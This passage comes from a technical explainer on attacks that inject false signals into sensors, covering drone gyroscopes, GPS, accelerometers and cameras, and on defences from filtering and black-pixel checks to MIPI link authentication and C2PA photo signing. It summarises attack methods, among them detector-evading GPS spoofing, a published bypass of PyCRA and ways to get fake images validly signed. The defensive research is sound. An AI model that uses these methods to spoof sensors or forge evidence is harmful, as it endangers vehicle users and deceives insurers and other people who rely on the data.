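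An attacker can reduce the innovations by predicting the filter's estimate. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) assumes that the attacker attaches a small spoofing device with its own motion sensors to the vehicle. The device runs the same type of fusion software as the victim and includes its own earlier false positions in the calculation, so the false signal can follow the victim's estimate closely. In experiments based on a common drone autopilot, the injected false positions did not trigger detection. However, because r = d/K, a smaller innovation allows only a slower drift, so the attack takes longer.

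Other checks predict motion from the commands a controller sends to the motors. They suit drones and cars better than fall detectors, which have no record of what the person intended to do.

### Feedback control

In a drone or scooter, a false reading makes the vehicle move, which changes the next true reading. This feedback can weaken or strengthen an attack, depending mainly on how fast the false signal varies.

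Let L be the loop gain, which describes how strongly the controller and the machine together respond to a measured error at a given frequency. A gust of wind that would move the machine by w without the controller moves it by w/(1 + L). A false offset of n in the sensor reading moves the machine by −n·L/(1 + L). L is generally a complex number, but a few real values show the pattern.

| Loop gain L | Share of a real disturbance that remains | Movement caused by a false reading |
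|---|---|---|
| 100, typical of slow changes | 1% | 99% of its size |
| 0.01, typical of very fast changes | 99% | 1% of its size |
| −0.8, where delays reverse the response | 500% | 400% of its size |

The controller cancels slow changes in the wind almost perfectly, and for the same reason it follows slow changes in a false reading just as closely. Fast oscillations have little effect because the machine can't move that quickly, which fits the earlier finding that flight controllers withstand most false gyroscope oscillations above 5 Hz. At frequencies in between, delays can make the controller push at the wrong moment and amplify the disturbance.

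Steady false rotation readings are especially harmful because their effects build up. Han and Kim added a constant error of 0.06 radians per second, about 3.4 degrees per second, to the gyroscope readings of a simulated hovering drone. The innermost controller immediately began rotating the drone the other way to bring the reading back to zero, and after nine seconds the drone had tilted by 38 degrees.

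The drone's fusion software eventually corrects such an error, but the innermost controller uses the gyroscope's readings before the correction arrives, so even an accurate correction can come too late. No other sensor measures rotation rate directly, so the software has to infer the error from the drone's growing drift. In 50 trials with each sensor, the software took an average of 2.46 seconds to begin correcting the gyroscope error and 0.14 seconds to begin correcting an accelerometer error of comparable initial effect. The drone strayed up to 404.5 metres on average in the gyroscope trials and 2.2 metres in the accelerometer trials.

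Han and Kim then trained a program to vary the gyroscope error while observing the drone from outside. The program steered drones into a target area with a radius of 10 metres in 85.1% of attempts, and 76% of the successful attacks escaped a recent anomaly detector. They assumed that an attacker could inject the chosen errors, so these figures are an upper limit on steering and don't measure how often an attack with sound would succeed.

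### What to do after an alarm

A drone that detects an attack still needs a way to stay in the air. It could land at once, but the ground below may be unsafe or under the attacker's control. Recovery methods are designed to replace the false readings or correct the drone's commands.

Early methods concentrated on preventing a crash. In one test, a drone using such a method survived an attack on its gyroscope but continued flying at 15 metres, below its minimum altitude of 25 metres. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained a recovery controller to respect altitude limits, boundaries and obstacles as well. It recovered vehicles in 92.1% of attacks and followed all of these rules in 87.5%, using about 15% more computing on real vehicles. They considered attacks on only one sensor at a time, so these figures do not cover the shared causes described above.

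Another approach rebuilds the missing readings from a sensor that still works. In *Gyro-Mag*, Lee (2025) uses the relation between rotation and the magnetic field to estimate what the gyroscope should have measured. Earlier methods based on a model of the vehicle worked for only about 10 to 16 seconds, but acoustic attacks can last a minute. Over a 61-second recording of a person running, the path calculated from Lee's estimates had a correlation of 0.9997 with the path from the real gyroscope, and over 223 seconds the correlation was 0.9575.

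Lee reports an overall resilience of 99.78% and a false-positive rate of 0.052%. These results depend on an undisturbed magnetometer, and an attacker who added a magnet to the loudspeaker could falsify the replacement data too. Correlation also measures only how similar two paths are in shape, so it can be high even if one path is longer than the other, which may be acceptable for a game controller but not for a drone returning home.

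A fall detector doesn't have to keep an aircraft stable, so it can respond more simply when its sensors disagree. It can prompt the user to confirm that they are all right and alert a carer if they don't answer. This would also work for an ordinary sensor fault.

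## Can a sensor detect that it is being interfered with?

Cross-checks compare readings that the sensors have already produced. Engineers can also act earlier, inside the sensor, by blocking a false signal or measuring the interference.

### Keeping the signal out

The right shield depends on the signal. Wang and colleagues, who built the sensor Trojans described earlier, list metal casings against radio waves, opaque materials against lasers and foam against sound. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that in *Ghost Talk*, even a shield with large gaps weakened the injected radio signal by 40 decibels. An attacker would need 10,000 times the power to make up for that.

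But a shield can also block what the sensor is supposed to measure. A microphone needs an opening for sound, and a light sensor works behind a metal mesh but not behind a solid magnetic shield. When researchers used foam to protect hard drives from sound, it did not weaken low-frequency sound, and it made the drives 10°C hotter, which can itself cause a failure.

In the *Ghost Talk* headset tests, a low-pass filter weakened the injected signal by 40 decibels but let ordinary audio through. The filter has to come before the amplifier because a later one can't remove the false reading that the amplifier's squared term creates. In amplifier research reviewed by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, early filtering reduced false offsets by a factor of up to 12.5, but the extra parts can be bulky and add noise.

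An anti-aliasing filter in front of the ADC does a similar job. *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, February 2026), an automated search for sensor weaknesses, tested four motion sensors, only one of which had an analog filter before the ADC. Sound still caused false readings in that sensor, but only in a very narrow band of frequencies.

An amplifier with a differential input can also reduce interference. It measures the difference between two wires, so interference that reaches both equally cancels out. In the *Ghost Talk* tests, this weakened injected signals by up to 30 decibels, to about a thirtieth of their original voltage. A more linear amplifier has a smaller squared term, B·s(t)², but this helps less because the injected part grows with the square of the attacker's amplitude. Making B a hundred times smaller only forces the attacker to use ten times the amplitude to produce the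 same effect.

Xiao and colleagues rate anti-aliasing as cheap, easy to maintain and unlikely to interfere with normal use. They say better filters and more linear amplifiers require expert work. Sometimes a better transducer is enough. For example, the one phone that rejected the ultrasonic commands in *DolphinAttack* had a design that suppresses ultrasound.

Manufacturers already test electronics for electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), to check that ordinary interference doesn't disrupt them. Passing is weak evidence that a device can withstand a deliberate attack, because the tests cover a limited range of frequencies, strengths and waveforms, and an attacker can search for the signal that disrupts the device most. One microphone in the *PhyFuzz* tests gave false audio under modulated radio waves but not under plain ones, so a test with plain waves would have missed the problem. Tests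 with sound can also miss weaknesses, because some hard drives are vulnerable in bands only a few hertz wide, which a test that moves in steps of 10 hertz can skip. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* reports that earlier attacks on cameras also worked against systems that met EMC rules.

### Pixels that should stay dark

These measures usually weaken an interfering signal without removing it, so a device also needs a way to detect what gets through. A camera can check the covered pixels it uses to correct its black level, because their values should hardly change, whatever is in front of the lens. The picture is a poor guide because its pixels change with every movement and shadow.

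*Lightweight Detection*, published in September 2026, uses these optically black pixels as an alarm. Without an attack, a black pixel has the value K = n, where n is noise. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. The designer picks a small false-alarm rate ε and a threshold θ such that

N(θ) = 1 − ε,

and the program reports an attack if K > θ. (The paper prints N(θ) = ε, which would flag almost every clean reading if ε is small.)

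Interference that raises K by δ goes unnoticed if n + δ ≤ θ, which has probability N(θ − δ). To change r rows of the picture without triggering the alarm, the attacker must escape notice in all of them. If the rows are independent, the probability is

(N(θ − δ))^r.

With a 0.8 chance of escaping in each row, the chance over 20 rows is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012.

The result depends heavily on independence between rows, which the paper calls approximate. δ probably doesn't vary independently from row to row, even if the noise does, because every row shares the same cable, antenna position and transmitter. Suppose the interference barely reaches the black pixels in half of all frames, where the attacker has a 0.98 chance of escaping detection per row, and reaches them strongly in the other half, where the chance is 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but over 20 rows the attacker escapes in about 33%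 of frames, instead of the 1.2% expected if the rows were independent.

Checking more rows also raises the chance of a false alarm. The main test sensor had 1,944 rows, and the program flagged a frame if any row passed the threshold. To keep false alarms to 2.5% of frames, each row could pass the threshold by chance in only about one frame in 77,000, assuming the rows were independent.

The researchers transmitted at 25 to 100 MHz and 1 to 5 watts, from 5 to 20 centimetres away. They tested four CMOS sensors and also varied the burst length, antenna angle, cable length and sensor temperature. Most manufacturers don't let users read the real black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used their raw values.

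The standard deviation of the black pixels, a measure of how much they vary, averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one. The team tested two rules. One set a threshold of 21.69 on the raw values, which normally average about 16, and the other set a threshold of about 3 on the standard deviation for the main sensor.

The ROC-AUC in the table is the probability that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one. The equal error rate is the share of attacked frames the program misses when its threshold is set so that it falsely flags the same share of clean frames.

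| Rule and sensor | Black pixels used | ROC-AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values, main sensor | 16 columns, all rows | 99.6% | 0.025 |
| Raw values, main sensor | 1 column, all rows | 95.8% | 0.108 |
| Raw values, main sensor | 16 columns, 3 or 4 rows | 87.9% | 0.188 |
| Standard deviation, main sensor | 16 columns, all rows | 99.6% | 0.027 |
| Standard deviation, three other sensors | 4 or 16 columns, all rows | 98.0% to 99.2% | 0.009 to 0.042 |

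The check takes about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a small computer. A neural network was slightly more accurate but took 100 to 200 milliseconds, too long for ordinary video.

At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 0.027 means about 0.8 false alarms a second, so the software would have to combine several frames, for example by majority vote. The team calculates that an attacker's chance of escaping notice in 30 successive frames is 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, which again assumes independence. But an attacker who finds a setting that the check misses may escape notice in frame after frame by reusing it. The team also chose each threshold to produce the equal error rate on the data they had collected, so a threshold fixed in advance might do somewhat worse.

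An attacker might also try to avoid the black pixels. They make up less than 1% of each row, so a transmitter could in principle pause while the camera reads them. The paper argues that this would be difficult because exposure and readout overlap, so a burst aimed at one row also disturbs the black pixels of the next. The experiments don't settle this because their bursts were much longer than a single row. The shortest lasted 6.7 milliseconds, which would cover almost 400 rows if the camera takes 33.3 milliseconds to read 1,944 rows, or about 17 microseconds per row.

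The method may also miss interference in rows that the receiver discards, because the black pixels in those rows are lost too. Software could check for this by counting the rows that arrive. In older CCD cameras, an attacker can target individual pixels, and the paper says the method would need separate testing on those cameras.

Weak attacks were less of a problem. Below 2 watts, the coloured strips were barely visible, but the black pixels still reacted. At 20 centimetres, neither the picture nor the black pixels showed any effect.

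### Dummy circuits and unpredictable sampling

The black pixels already built into an image sensor work as a dummy sensor, which is an older technique. A dummy sensor is a circuit that picks up the same interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured, so any change in its output must come from something else.

*Ghost Talk* used the signal from a spare conductor to estimate the voltage that the radio waves were adding to the sensor, then subtracted it. This recovered the original signal after a short delay at the start of the attack.

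The dummy has to match the real circuit closely. If the real sensor picks up a false 2.5 g and the dummy picks up only 95% of that, subtraction leaves an error of 0.125 g. Matching is practical for a thermometer or a microphone but, according to *Lightweight Detection*, impractical for a camera with millions of pixels.

Interference from sound is harder to detect with a dummy sensor than interference from radio waves. For the older man's fall detector, a dummy with a fixed capacitor in place of the moving mass might pick up the same radio interference without responding to movement. A dummy for sound would need a mass on springs, which would also respond to movement. Many gyroscopes already contain a second, identical mass to cancel unwanted vibrations, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that ultrasound still affects these gyroscopes.

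Another approach is to make the sampling unpredictable. Earlier, a vibration at 2,502 Hz looked like a slow 2 Hz movement because the ADC took a sample exactly every 10 milliseconds. If it instead delays each sample by a random amount of up to 0.4 milliseconds, about one cycle of the vibration, each sample catches the vibration at a random point. A false vibration with a peak of 2.5 g then averages out to an error of about

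2.5/√(2 × 100) ≈ 0.18 g

over 100 samples. Genuine walking is almost unaffected, since it completes less than a thousandth of a cycle in 0.4 milliseconds. A single sample can still be wrong by 2.5 g, though, and averaging enough samples to prevent this would also blur the short peak of a real fall.

Trippel and colleagues proposed a more targeted version, in which the sensor takes two samples half a vibration cycle apart and averages them. At the resonant frequency, one sample is as far above the true value as the other is below it, so the errors cancel. Neither method removes an offset that clipping or rectification has created before the ADC.

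Zhang and Rasmussen's method, which Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, switches the sensor on and off in a secret pattern. For each reading, the device draws n random bits and takes two samples per bit, one with the sensor off and one with it on. The off sample comes first if the bit is 0 and second if it is 1. The off samples should be near zero, and the on samples should agree with one another. An attacker who adds a false voltage to the wire must guess every bit to avoid detection, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ten bits, the chance is 1 in 1,024, but the ADC has to take 20 samples for each reading.

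The method detects interference on the wires because that interference continues while the sensor is off. A false signal produced in the transducer would stop and start with the sensor, so the method could miss sound that shakes an accelerometer's mass.

### Switching off the emitter

An *active* sensor, such as lidar, sonar and some wheel-speed sensors, sends out energy and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a test for such sensors. The sensor stops transmitting for a few milliseconds at random moments. A real object only reflects energy, so its signal should disappear, and any signal that remains comes from another source.

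An attacker who knows about the test will try to stop transmitting when the sensor does. The silence comes at random times, so the attacker can't predict it and has to react. Noticing the silence and switching off a transmitter both take time, because no physical signal can drop to zero instantly.

The sensor's own signal takes time to fade too, possibly longer than the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ and compares it with the measured signal y. Over a silent period of T samples it calculates

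g = (1/T) · Σ(y − ŷ)²,

and raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold based on the sensor's noise. In one example, the attacker's signal faded in 2 milliseconds, about 15 times as fast as the sensor's own. The comparison still revealed it.

The same test can help recover the true reading. Suppose a wheel-speed sensor receives one signal at 50 Hz and another at 120 Hz. If only the 50 Hz signal fades as predicted during the silence, the 120 Hz signal is false and the software can ignore it.

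*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) presents a way around PyCRA. The physical delay protects the sensor only if the sensor takes a sample before the attacker's signal has faded. An attacker who samples faster than the sensor can notice the silence and stop before the sensor's next sample. If the sensor samples every millisecond, the attacker can stop within a tenth of a millisecond, and the silence begins just after one sample, the attacker's signal will be gone by the next.

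The team built PyCRA's test into a medical drop counter and bypassed the test completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. They concluded that at the time there was no robust and general defence against false signals to active sensors.

A faster ADC would narrow the gap but require more computation. Shoukry and colleagues also propose a "confusion phase", in which the sensor transmits so weakly that an attacker needs longer to tell whether it has stopped. This helps only if it makes the attacker's reaction time longer than the victim's sampling interval.

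The microphones and motion sensors in most phones can't use this test because they send nothing out. An implanted pacemaker can use a version of it because it both measures the heart and stimulates it. After a contraction, heart tissue cannot contract again for a short time. In *Ghost Talk*, the device therefore checks for heartbeats during that time, which would reveal a forged signal.

### Searching for unknown weaknesses

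All of these defences require the designer to know which signals to expect. *PhyFuzz* searches for unexpected ones before a sensor goes into a product. It adapts fuzzing, a software testing method in which a tester gives a program many unusual inputs and watches for crashes. The physical version aims sound, laser light and radio waves at a sensor from 10 centimetres away.

There are infinitely many signals to try, and a sensor rarely fails in an obvious way, such as by crashing. The program therefore describes each signal by its frequency, amplitude, phase and modulation type, and uses the sensor's readings to choose the next one.

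It first records the undisturbed sensor for a long time and notes the normal range of features such as the average, the spread and the energy at certain frequencies. It then plays each test signal for three seconds and counts how many range-widths each feature lies outside its normal range. For a feature f above the range, the score is

(f − max)/(max − min), rounded down.

If an accelerometer's average is normally between 0.99 and 1.01 g and a test raises it to 1.075 g, the score is 3. The scores for all features form a list, and the program rates the signal by

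0.2 × (size of the list) + 0.8 × (distance to the most similar earlier list).

The first term rewards a strong effect, and the second rewards a new kind of effect. The second has four times the weight, which helps stop the program from finding the same weakness repeatedly. The program keeps signals that produce a new list, varies them and tries again.

Zheng and colleagues found 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed, in 13 sensors of nine types, including microphones and motion, pressure, light and colour sensors. They counted the way a signal gets in and what the circuit then does to it as separate vulnerabilities, so the total is larger than the number of distinct attacks.

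The usual alternative is a sweep, which plays one frequency after another at full strength. On one pressure sensor, a sweep produced 85 abnormal readings and *PhyFuzz* produced 645 in about the same time. In four such comparisons, *PhyFuzz* needed 37 to 300 tests to find the most types of vulnerability, while the sweeps needed 800 to 2,802. A full search took about two hours with a laser, six or seven with sound and 12 to 14 with radio waves.

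A test that finds no weakness doesn't prove that a sensor is safe. *PhyFuzz* found nothing wrong with one CMOS camera sensor that the black-pixel researchers had disturbed. Those researchers used an amplifier and lower frequencies, whereas *PhyFuzz* transmitted without an amplifier and mostly at much higher frequencies. The vulnerable frequencies of two well-known motion sensors also differed somewhat from those in earlier studies, which may reflect differences between production batches, so a test of one sample might miss a weakness in another.

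Deliberate weaknesses are even harder to find this way, because a hardware Trojan may respond only to a signal that lasts longer than three seconds or follows a certain pattern. Wang and colleagues consider testing for all such signals impractical.

### Light and sound that enter by the normal path

Most of the methods above cannot detect in-band signals, such as a voice from a loudspeaker or a picture from a projector, because they look for a response that the sensor shouldn't have.

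| Method | Result with in-band light or sound |
|---|---|
| Shields and filters | Fail, since blocking the signal would also block real measurements |
| Black pixels | Fail, since their cover keeps out the attacker's light as well |
| Dummy sensor | Fails, since it does not respond to the measured quantity |
| Random sampling times | Fail against slow signals |
| Secret on-off pattern | Fails, since switching off the sensor also removes the false signal |
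| PyCRA | Can detect false echoes at active sensors, but not a change to the object itself |
| *PhyFuzz* | Does not look for such signals |

Randomness can still help in some cases. Xiao and colleagues list a defence in which a camera exposes its rows in random order. A flickering lamp would then produce scattered bright and dark rows instead of stripes, though each row would still have the wrong brightness.

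The signal may also carry traces of its source. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe a method that recognises played-back speech by a band of frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices don't. For light sensors, an upper limit on brightness can reveal a lamp or laser that saturates the sensor. Both checks rely on flaws in the attacker's equipment or an overly strong signal, so neither would detect a false signal that matches a real one in every feature they measure.

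## What does signing or encrypting sensor data prove?

Once a reading is digitized, cryptography can protect it much better than any plausibility check. A valid tag or signature shows that a device with a certain secret key processed exactly these numbers, but not how the numbers were produced. How much it proves therefore depends on where in the sensor pipeline the protection starts.

### An authenticated link from sensor to processor

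Feed substitution works because an ordinary camera link accepts any pixels in the right format. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the link's standard, has added security specifications. Its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes protection that runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so any change to the data in the cables and bridges between them would be detected.

The two chips first identify each other using SPDM, a general protocol for authenticating hardware. In a typical exchange, the processor sends the sensor a random number. The sensor signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip and returns the signature with a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The number is new each time, so a signature recorded in an earlier session will not pass the check. The sensor can authenticate the processor in the same way.

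The chips then agree on a session key. In the classic method, the sensor picks a secret number a and the processor picks b. They exchange gᵃ and gᵇ, calculated modulo a large prime p, and both can then compute

gᵃᵇ mod p.

An eavesdropper would need a or b to compute the same key, and the method relies on these being impractical to work out. An interposer could instead agree on one key with the sensor and another with the processor, then alter everything sent between them. To prevent this, the sensor signs the exchanged values so that the interposer can't replace them with its own.

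From then on, the sensor sends a message authentication code, or tag, with its data. MIPI's simpler option computes the tag with AES-CMAC. The sensor splits the data into 16-byte blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, and calculates

cᵢ = E(K, cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where E is AES encryption with the session key K, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The last result, after a small adjustment to the final block, is the tag. Every step feeds into the next, so changing a single pixel changes the tag. An attacker without K has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing a full 128-bit tag.

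As with wireless readings, the tag must also cover a counter so that an attacker can't replay old data. If the older man's accelerometer had such a link, an interposer could no longer hide a fall by replaying earlier readings.

Encryption without a tag would do little to stop tampering. MIPI's second option can encrypt the data with AES-CTR, which combines each bit x with a secret bit k and sends x ⊕ k. If an attacker flips the bit on the wire, the receiver's decrypted bit flips too. For example, a dark pixel of 50 is 00110010 in binary, so an attacker can brighten it to 178 by flipping the first bit, without knowing the key. MIPI's specifications therefore offer encryption only in addition to the tag.

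Designers can choose how often the sensor sends a tag. One tag per frame adds little data, but a single corrupted row then makes the whole frame fail verification. If interference corrupts one row in a thousand at random, about 86% of frames with 1,944 rows contain at least one bad row. A separate 16-byte tag for each row would identify the bad ones but add about 31 kilobytes per frame. Either way, the attacker can still make the camera lose image data, so the system has to treat missing data as a fault.

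The framework also lets designers save power and processing by protecting only part of a frame or turning protection off for some frames. This is risky because an attacker who knows which rows are unprotected can put a false stop sign there. In Peri and Wool's tests on a car's camera, the sign needed only about 11% of the rows.

Until recently, MIPI's framework protected the pixels but not the commands that the processor sends to the sensor. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a specification, released in December 2025, that protects these commands. They travel over the camera's control channel, which is based on the same I2C bus that many motion sensors use. A similar check on commands to a drone's motion sensor would reject a forged sleep command.

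### Few devices have such a link

MIPI Alliance designed the first release of the framework for the long cables inside vehicles. The Alliance says the framework could also be used in connected devices and industrial cameras, but names no phone or cheap device that has adopted it. Only members can access the specifications, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

Hardware requirements and startup delay are two likely obstacles. The AES-CMAC option is meant for sensors with limited hardware, but even these sensors need a private key, a certificate and secure storage for both. The handshake also delays the first picture after the camera switches on. MIPI is developing a mode that halves the number of handshake operations. The delay would be a bigger problem for a wearable that repeatedly switches its sensors off to save power than for a car, unless the wearable could keep its session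 key.

Phones have started to produce signed sensor data in another way. In September 2026, Apple introduced a custom image sensor that signs its own pixels, in the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). To take a signed photo, the owner has to choose a mode called Apple Reference Image. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was unavailable in China at launch, and that people in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

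### From the processor to a signed file

Link authentication protects the pixels only until they reach the processor. If the main operating system then receives them, malicious software can change them, as in the attacks on stored inputs described earlier. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor that the main operating system cannot read or change, can prevent this.

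In *Signing Right Away*, Jang's 2025 proposal for a secure camera, software inside this area checks and decrypts the sensor's data, turns the raw pixels into an ordinary picture, and signs the result. The main operating system receives only the signed file.

Anyone can verify the final signature without being able to forge one, because signing uses a private key and checking uses a public key. Only the sensor and processor can check a tag on the link, because it depends on the key K that they share, and either of them could have made it.

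C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains the main standard for such files. The camera calculates a hash H(x), a short fingerprint of the picture x, and puts it in a record called a manifest together with statements about when and how it took the picture. It then signs the part of the manifest that ties all of this together, which C2PA calls the claim. To check a file, a program

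- recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest,
- checks the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate, and
- checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list.

C2PA (2025) says that signing shows that nobody has tampered with the record and that a known signer made it, but that it is "not a cure-all for misinformation".

Some phones now sign photos by default. Lynch and Hanna (2025) write on Google's blog that the Pixel 10's camera app attaches C2PA credentials to every photo and has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. But support is concentrated in professional cameras and flagship phones, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*

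Signatures are of limited use to a machine-learning system while most genuine pictures are unsigned. If the system accepts unsigned pictures, an attacker can simply remove the manifest, but rejecting them would exclude most genuine pictures. The system must also check the signature somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A server can check the file before its model analyses it, but malicious software on a phone could switch off an ordinary app's check, or change the picture after the check and before it reaches the model. A model on the phone would need to run inside the trusted execution environment, or at least receive its input from there.

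### A valid signature on a false picture

Suppose an insurer lets customers claim for water damage with a signed photo, and a model estimates the repair costs. A customer whose kitchen is dry generates a picture of a flooded one. They open the phone and replace the camera with a converter that sends the generated pixels over the ordinary camera link.

The phone processes these pixels inside its trusted execution environment, adds the correct time and signs the file with its genuine key. The insurer's server finds that the hash matches, the signature is valid and the certificate is on the trust list. The model then correctly recognises a flooded kitchen in the image. Everything after the camera link has worked as intended, but the signature has made the false picture more convincing, a problem Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out".

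An authenticated link would have stopped the customer, because the converter has no key that the phone accepts. *Signing Right Away* therefore combines such a link with trusted execution and a C2PA signature. The signed file would also record that the picture came through a protected link, so the insurer could reject files that lack this record.

Jang writes that the design "guarantees the provenance of digital media", but built only a small part of it. The prototype calculated an AES-CMAC tag for each frame and sent it to a small computer. The handshake, the encryption, the trusted execution environment and the signed file were still planned. Calculating the tag took about ten million clock cycles per frame, so 30 frames a second would require a clock of at least 300 MHz, which the chip could not practically reach.

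The measurement doesn't support Jang's general conclusion that reprogrammable chips of this kind can't authenticate high-resolution video in real time without dedicated cryptographic circuits. A frame of 1,920 × 1,232 pixels at 10 bits each has 184,800 blocks, so the module took about 54 cycles per block. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so a circuit that does one round per cycle needs about 11 cycles per block. Clocked at around 61 MHz, it could process the same video in real time.

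The larger problem with the claim is the word "provenance". If the full design were built without mistakes, a valid file would show that the pixels came from a genuine sensor in a genuine device. Jang describes the chain of trust as starting when photons strike the sensor, but the cryptography starts only after the sensor has converted the resulting charge into numbers.

Apple's system is the closest available product to this design, and it also begins at the sensor. Apple argues that signing at the end of processing leaves a system vulnerable to false pixels on the camera link and to a compromised operating system. Apple is describing its competitors, but the insurance example supports its argument. In reference mode, the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, and its own firmware can't modify them. A separate security processor signs information from outside the sensor, such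 as the focal length.

Turning the signed raw data into a viewable picture would break the sensor's signature, so Apple moves this step from the phone to its own servers. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures and confirm that the parts belong to the same phone, which would reveal a genuine sensor from another iPhone. They then produce the picture and sign it with two algorithms, one designed to resist quantum computers.

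Apple dates photos using timestamps it signs itself, rather than relying on the phone's clock. The phone collects one of these timestamps every 15 minutes on average and requests another after taking a photo, so the photo must have been taken between the two. If the phone is offline from nine in the morning until five in the afternoon, a photo taken at noon can only be dated to a window of about eight hours. That may be precise enough for a news photo, but a system that matches camera images to lidar scans needs to know the time to within a fraction of a second.

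The feature also covers only single photographs. An app that analyses live video on the same phone gets no protection from it.

### When keys and certificates fail

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6 III camera, mainly for news organisations. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera could combine several raw images into one photo and signed the result even if one of them came from a camera without the signing function.

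Horshack first used a photo of a screenshot. He then wrote a program that converted any picture into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture had a purple tint. Horshack, quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, attributed the tint to his simple colour conversion, not to a limit of the method.

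The private key stayed secret, but the camera's software used it to sign the wrong data, so moving the key into a trusted execution environment would not have helped. The software needed a rule to sign only pixels from the camera's own sensor, in every mode.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so authentic photos from the same period also lost their proof of origin. The flaw had been there since the launch, so people could not trust even the earliest signatures.

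Revocation also works only if someone checks for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras could keep signing images as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service. The available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug image. When Horshack turned that check on, his images failed. C2PA's official trust list has been live since January 2026, and *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026* lists a revocation check as one of the four steps in validating a file.

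Earlier camera signatures failed more seriously. The security company ElcomSoft announced in November 2010 that it had broken Canon's photo authentication system, and in April 2011 that it had broken Nikon's. Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* explains that the Nikon camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately and signed both hashes with a private key. This design was reasonable, but the camera stored the key so poorly that ElcomSoft could extract it.

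An attacker who has the signing key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer, without the camera. If many cameras share one key, a single extraction compromises them all, and revoking the key invalidates every photo they signed. Separate keys limit this damage. TechSpot reports that Apple can revoke a single image or all images from one sensor. Apple's servers also score how well each image matches the camera hardware's characteristics, which might expose generated images signed with a stolen key.

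### False numbers with a valid signature

No key can protect a reading before it exists as a number. If v is the voltage from the real event and u the voltage that an attacker adds, the sensor produces

x = ADC(v + u) and tag = F(K, i, x),

where i is the counter and F the function that computes the tag. The calculation of the tag uses x, and x doesn't reveal how much of the voltage was u. The motionless accelerometer that reported 0.64 g instead of 1 g because its amplifier clipped would, with a perfect authenticated link, report 0.64 g with a valid tag.

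Putting everything on one chip doesn't change this. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that a sensor, its ADC and a processor can share a chip whose only outside connection is digital and protected, but that attacks using sound have still succeeded against motion sensors with digital outputs.

Radio interference can alter a camera's signal before or after its conversion to digital form. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it changed bits on the cable after conversion, which an authenticated link would detect. The coloured bands in their 2025 experiments probably arose before conversion, so a signing sensor would sign them along with the street scene. But the sensor could also sign the black pixels in the same frame, which would let a checker look for interference in data that nobody had altered since capture.

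Signed metadata have the same weakness. Jang proposes taking the location from trusted hardware and passing it directly to the trusted execution environment. This keeps malicious software from changing the location, but a trusted satellite-navigation receiver still calculates a false location if it receives counterfeit signals.

The table shows what each protection does by itself, assuming that it has no flaws of its own.

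| Attack route | Authenticated link | Trusted execution environment | Signed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, light or radio waves before the ADC | No effect | No effect | Signs the false reading |
| Radio waves that change bits on the link | Detects it, but may lose frames | No effect | Signs the false data |
| Interposer that alters or replays data | Detects it | No effect | Signs the false data |
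| Substitute sensor or feed without a valid key | Rejects it | No effect | Signs the false data |
| Hardware Trojan in the genuine sensor | No effect | No effect | Signs the false reading |
| Malicious software in the main operating system | No effect | Keeps it away from data inside | Reveals changes made after signing |
| Changes to the finished file | No effect | No effect | Reveals them |
| Theft of the signing key | No effect | Makes it harder | Fails until checkers reject the certificate |
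| Counterfeit satellite-navigation signals | No effect | No effect | Signs the false position |
| Screen in front of the camera | No effect | No effect | Signs an honest picture of the screen |

The method in the last row needs no technical skill. Without opening the phone, the insurance customer could display the generated kitchen on a good monitor and photograph it. The sensor measures the light correctly, and the picture has the noise and lens effects of a real photo because a real camera took it. Apple's hardware score would presumably be high.

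Some Sony cameras offer a partial defense against passing off a photo of a monitor as a photo of a real scene. According to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*, the camera records depth information and signs it with the picture, so that a checker can tell whether the scene was three-dimensional. However, a genuine photo of a poster or a document would also show a flat surface, and a scale model of a flooded kitchen would have depth. An attacker may also be able to falsify the depth reading before the camera signs it, since it is another sensor measurement.

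## How practical are these attacks, and which have been used outside the laboratory?

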